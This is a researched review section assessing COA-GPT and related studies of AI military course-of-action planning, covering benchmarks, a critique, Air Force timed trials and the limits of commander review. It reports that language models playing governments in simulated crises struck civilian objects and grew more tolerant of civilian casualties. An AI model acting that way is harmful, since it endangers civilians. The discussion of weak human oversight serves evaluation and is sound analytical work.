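A small benchmark gives some idea of how much a better opponent reduces a planner's wins. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) generated plans for a friendly force in 50 invented scenarios and calculated the outcomes with a simple combat formula. The friendly force won 46 of the 50 battles against one randomly generated enemy response, but 41 when the enemy could draw eight responses and use the best. It still won only 41 when five software agents drafted the friendly plans, tested them against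 enemy responses and revised the most promising. Simple sampling programs wrote these plans, and the researchers tested no language model, so the benchmark is little help in estimating how far COA-GPT's results would fall against a better opponent.

TigerClaw has no civilians, so a planner inclined to attack them would lose no points. This matters because language models have chosen civilian targets in simulations that include them. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 play national governments in 90 simulated crises. All three models attacked civilian objects, from an average of 0.9 strikes per simulation for Gemini to almost 3.5 for Llama. They also tolerated more civilian casualties as the crises went on. However, these models were playing governments rather than commanding tank platoons, and newer models may behave differently.

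### The "body count" objection

The most detailed published critique of COA-GPT is by Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) compares COA-GPT's measurements with the "body count" of the Vietnam War, when American officials used enemy dead to measure progress. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and the figures couldn't measure the enemy's will to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites General Douglas Kinnard's finding that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

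Gallitelli thinks COA-GPT's count of enemy casualties could make the plan that kills the most enemies look best, even if an envelopment would have achieved the aim with less fighting. The count also ignores harm to civilians and the war's wider purpose.

The comparison fits only partly, because TigerClaw's score also includes river crossings and friendly losses, and the game counts the dead accurately, so nobody can inflate the numbers. But the score doesn't measure whether the force achieved its aim. Gallitelli describes it as rewarding the seizure of key terrain, which is too generous, because the only movement it rewards is crossing the river.

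Gallitelli's other main objection is that the system assumes "a perfectly observable and entirely deterministic world". He draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who wrote that commanders act on unreliable information and that accidents and delays upset even simple plans. Gallitelli warns of "tactical overfitting", meaning plans that are perfect for the simulator but useless outside it.

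Overfitting normally means that a model has learned its training examples too closely. The term fits the RL agents better than COA-GPT, because GPT-4 had no training on TigerClaw and never saw the scoring rules. Overfitting would be a real danger for COA-GPT if a staff generated hundreds of plans and kept those with the highest simulated scores, since some would win by exploiting quirks of the game.

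Gallitelli doesn't oppose the technology. He accepts that COA-GPT can write a plan in seconds, while a staff may need hours or days and usually has time to evaluate only two or three COAs. Software could offer dozens, each with a different maneuver, main direction of attack and level of risk. A headquarters with fewer planners would also be easier to move and harder to find.

COA-GPT's speed could plausibly carry over to real planning, but its ability to produce varied plans is untested. Goecks and Waytowich requested one plan at a time and did not measure how much the plans differed tactically, so thirty plans could all be versions of the same frontal attack.

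COA-GPT used OpenAI's general-purpose language models, with five sentences of doctrine in the prompt. Gallitelli mistakenly describes the models as "previously trained with military doctrine knowledge". The result therefore doesn't show what specialist military training would add. Five sentences of doctrine are also unlikely to standardize the quality of the plans, one of the advantages Gallitelli grants COA-GPT.

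For a second version of COA-GPT, Gallitelli proposes methods that represent uncertainty explicitly. One is the partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a decision-maker who can't see the true state of the world and must act on probabilities. The software would attach a confidence estimate and a range of risk to each plan and revise the plan during the battle. He also recommends live exercises in which both sides plan with AI, which would test the planner against a thinking opponent for the first time.

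### Understanding the problem before planning

Before a staff develops COAs, it has to work out what the problem is, a step called mission analysis. Goecks and Waytowich did most of this step for GPT-4 before prompting it. *MA-Bench*, an October 2026 benchmark from the companies Scale AI and Data Machines, tests whether language models can do mission analysis themselves.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had planning experts write ten fictional crises. Each comes with 10 to 12 documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some of the reports are unconfirmed, and some figures conflict. In one crisis, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians without a United Nations mandate while its staffs also plan for regime change. A good brief has to reflect that the two efforts must stay separate, or the protective mission will look like a pretext for invasion.

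The experts also wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for the briefs. Most describe something that a brief should contain and are worth 9, 5 or 2 points. The rest describe mistakes, such as presenting an uncertain assessment as fact, and cost 5 or 9 points. The score is

S = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) / (total points for requirements)

Suppose a scenario has three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one possible mistake that loses 9 points. A brief that misses only the 2-point requirement and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or about 0.88. A brief that meets all three requirements but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9)/16, or about 0.44.

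Twenty models each wrote at least three briefs per scenario, with a limit of 3,000 words. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right, for a score of 0.57, and the weakest got 38 percent. Models met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when they had to infer a judgment that the documents did not state.

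They were good at restating constraints (72 percent) and poor at identifying what the commander would need to know for later decisions (31 percent). That weakness is worrying for COA development, which depends on anticipating what will happen next.

About 60 percent of the unmet requirements were plain omissions, and under 2 percent involved incorrect or unsupported content. In the Cuban scenario, a table lists the governments offering help. One brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the passage three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners", so a staff using the brief would not know which governments to contact. The models also made an average of three to five of the listed mistakes per brief.

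The word limit explains some of the omissions, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.08 without it. Across five models, more computation before answering changed scores by at most 0.08 and sometimes lowered them.

Another language model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs. On a test sample of 190 items, it agreed with the majority of four military planners 78 percent of the time, excluding 26 items on which the planners split evenly. Judges from two other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order. The grading therefore seems about as reliable as the planners' own, although planners disagree a good deal about what counts as a pass.

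The benchmark has no human baseline. The planners graded briefs but didn't write any, because a planning team needs at least a week to produce one. A human staff might score 50 percent or 90 percent, so the best model's 62 percent doesn't show that models are worse than people at mission analysis.

Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Drinkall lists two of its products for the US military: Thunderforge, a planning and wargaming system, and Defense Llama, a language model adapted for tasks that include writing COAs. MA-Bench can grade complete planning systems as well as single models, so low scores for single models could help the company sell more elaborate systems. Scale AI has published the scenarios, requirements and graded briefs, so others can check the results.

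The two studies test different steps, so none of this contradicts the TigerClaw scores. But if a model had to write the description of the situation as well as the plan, the gaps in its description would carry over into its COAs.

### Timed trials against human staffs

The best-measured comparisons of AI tools and human planners come from three experiments the US Air Force held in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built planning aids, and the Air Force compared the results with those of military personnel working without them.

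| Experiment | Human planners | AI tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | No time published | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than the humans |
| DASH-2, mid-2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" overall; one tool's recommendations 70% valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Best tool 97% viable; humans 48% |

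The date of the first experiment comes from *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* by CSIAC, a Defense Department information center. The speed and error figures for DASH-1 come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

The DASH-2 tools produced each plan about 400 times faster than the humans did, but the task was narrower than developing a COA for a ground attack. Teams had to match the best available weapon to each target, according to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

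Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools. Henley reports that one adjustment would have raised the 70 percent figure above 90 percent.

DASH-3 is closer to what COA-GPT does. In it, American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. The times and viability rates in the table come from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said the tools were "up to 90%" faster. A drop from 19 minutes to under one would be about 95%, so the two figures probably describe different tasks or tools.

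The software's plans were twice as likely to be viable as the humans' and took a twentieth of the time to produce, which is impressive, but the conditions favored the software, as Ohlund explained to Breaking Defense. The organizers deliberately put the humans under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

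Both sides received about 20 pages of background documents, but the best tool's developers had cleaned up its spreadsheets and rewritten its narrative text in advance. The planning time of under a minute doesn't appear to include that work.

The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for the human planners overall. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports viability rates for the other tools or how many plans the evaluators judged. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best human team, or between the average tool and the average human team.

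Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model of the process, writing COAs is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the output amounted to "about 80% solutions", a good starting point that still needed work.

The DASH experiments did not test COA-GPT, and the Air Force did not identify the companies or explain which tools relied on language models. The results therefore support the general claim that software can write usable plans much faster than people, which the 2024 study asserted without timing anyone, but they do not show that GPT-4 can do this or that software can do it for attacks across a river.

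After a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, an Army leader named Bell said that his unit had found AI useful for other work but left COA development to the staff. His reason, according to Breaking Defense, was that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". This is one leader's judgment, and he gave no measurements to support it. The TigerClaw results don't show whether he is right, because the prompt mentioned no hills or lines of sight.

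### The Army's version in 2026

The version of COA-GPT that the Army Research Laboratory took to Project Convergence in July 2026 is a testbed for trying out different ways of planning with AI. Amar Marathe, who manages the program, described a "plug-and-play architecture" that lets researchers swap components without rebuilding the system. The company Hyssos Tech works with the laboratory on the interface for drawing on a shared map.

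Drawing could let commanders give feedback without the coordinates and game commands that the 2024 feedback had to include. It may also help several headquarters work from the same picture. The Army Research Laboratory plans to study how generative AI changes a planning staff's work and which skills planners will need.

The announcement of the current system contains no performance figures, such as planning times, ratings by officers or a comparison with a staff working by hand. The system's components can also be swapped, so the 2024 scores, which came from two early GPT-4 models, may be almost useless for judging it.

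Little public information exists about such systems. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a design study from South Korea, attributes the lack of published evaluations to security restrictions and companies' proprietary interests. The missing figures are therefore not evidence that COA-GPT performed badly in July, but without them the 2024 paper is the main public evidence.

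### Commander approval as a safeguard

Goecks and Waytowich did not test whether a commander's review catches bad plans. Every draft received the same two comments, so the experiment has no example of a reviewer noticing a flaw, missing one or rejecting a plan.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that human review offers much protection. Speaking of military generative AI in general, she said that "'Human-in-the-loop' is not always a meaningful mitigation". She argued that when a model draws on thousands of data points, a person can't check them all to find out whether its conclusion is wrong.

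In TigerClaw, the input is 33 units and four bridges and the output is 16 orders, so an officer could check the orders in a few minutes. Khlaaf's argument applies more strongly to a real headquarters, where the model would summarize documents that the commander has no time to read.

The later experiments suggest two further difficulties. First, omissions were the most common failure in MA-Bench, and a reviewer can't spot a missing fact without already knowing that it belongs there. Second, the DASH-2 tools with the highest output produced about 300 solutions per problem, which would take a reviewer five hours at one minute each. In practice, people would look at only the few solutions the software had ranked highest, so the ranking would largely determine their choice.

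Careful review also uses up the time the software saves. If an officer needs an hour to check a plan that took ten seconds to write, planning takes an hour. Commanders in a hurry will be tempted to check less, and Gallitelli expects tactical pressure to encourage such overreliance.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how much protection approval provides. They could plant known flaws in a set of plans, such as a unit sent to the wrong bridge or an objective with no unit assigned to it, and record what share officers catch when reviewing the plans under realistic time limits. The second feedback instruction in the 2024 study would make a good test case because it left no unit to seize Objective Lion.

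### What other papers take the result to prove

Later papers generally cite COA-GPT in support of weaker claims than its developers made. Park and colleagues correctly cite it as a sign that language models have potential for writing COAs quickly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, also correctly, use it as an example of research that scores plans in simulated battles without checking whether they follow doctrine.

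*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), a Council on Foreign Relations policy paper, cites COA-GPT in support of the idea that language models might one day recommend actions to political and strategic leaders. Its hypothetical example is a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. COA-GPT shows that a model can turn a description of forces into recommended actions. But the enemy in TigerClaw has no intentions, so the result is no evidence that the recommendations would be sound in a crisis, where the main difficulty is judging how another government will react.

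Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They base this on their own experiment, in which a small model, Mistral 7B, played eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. An instruction to consider de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57 percent. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their other objectives. Their argument does not depend on COA-GPT, so a critic should focus on that experiment.
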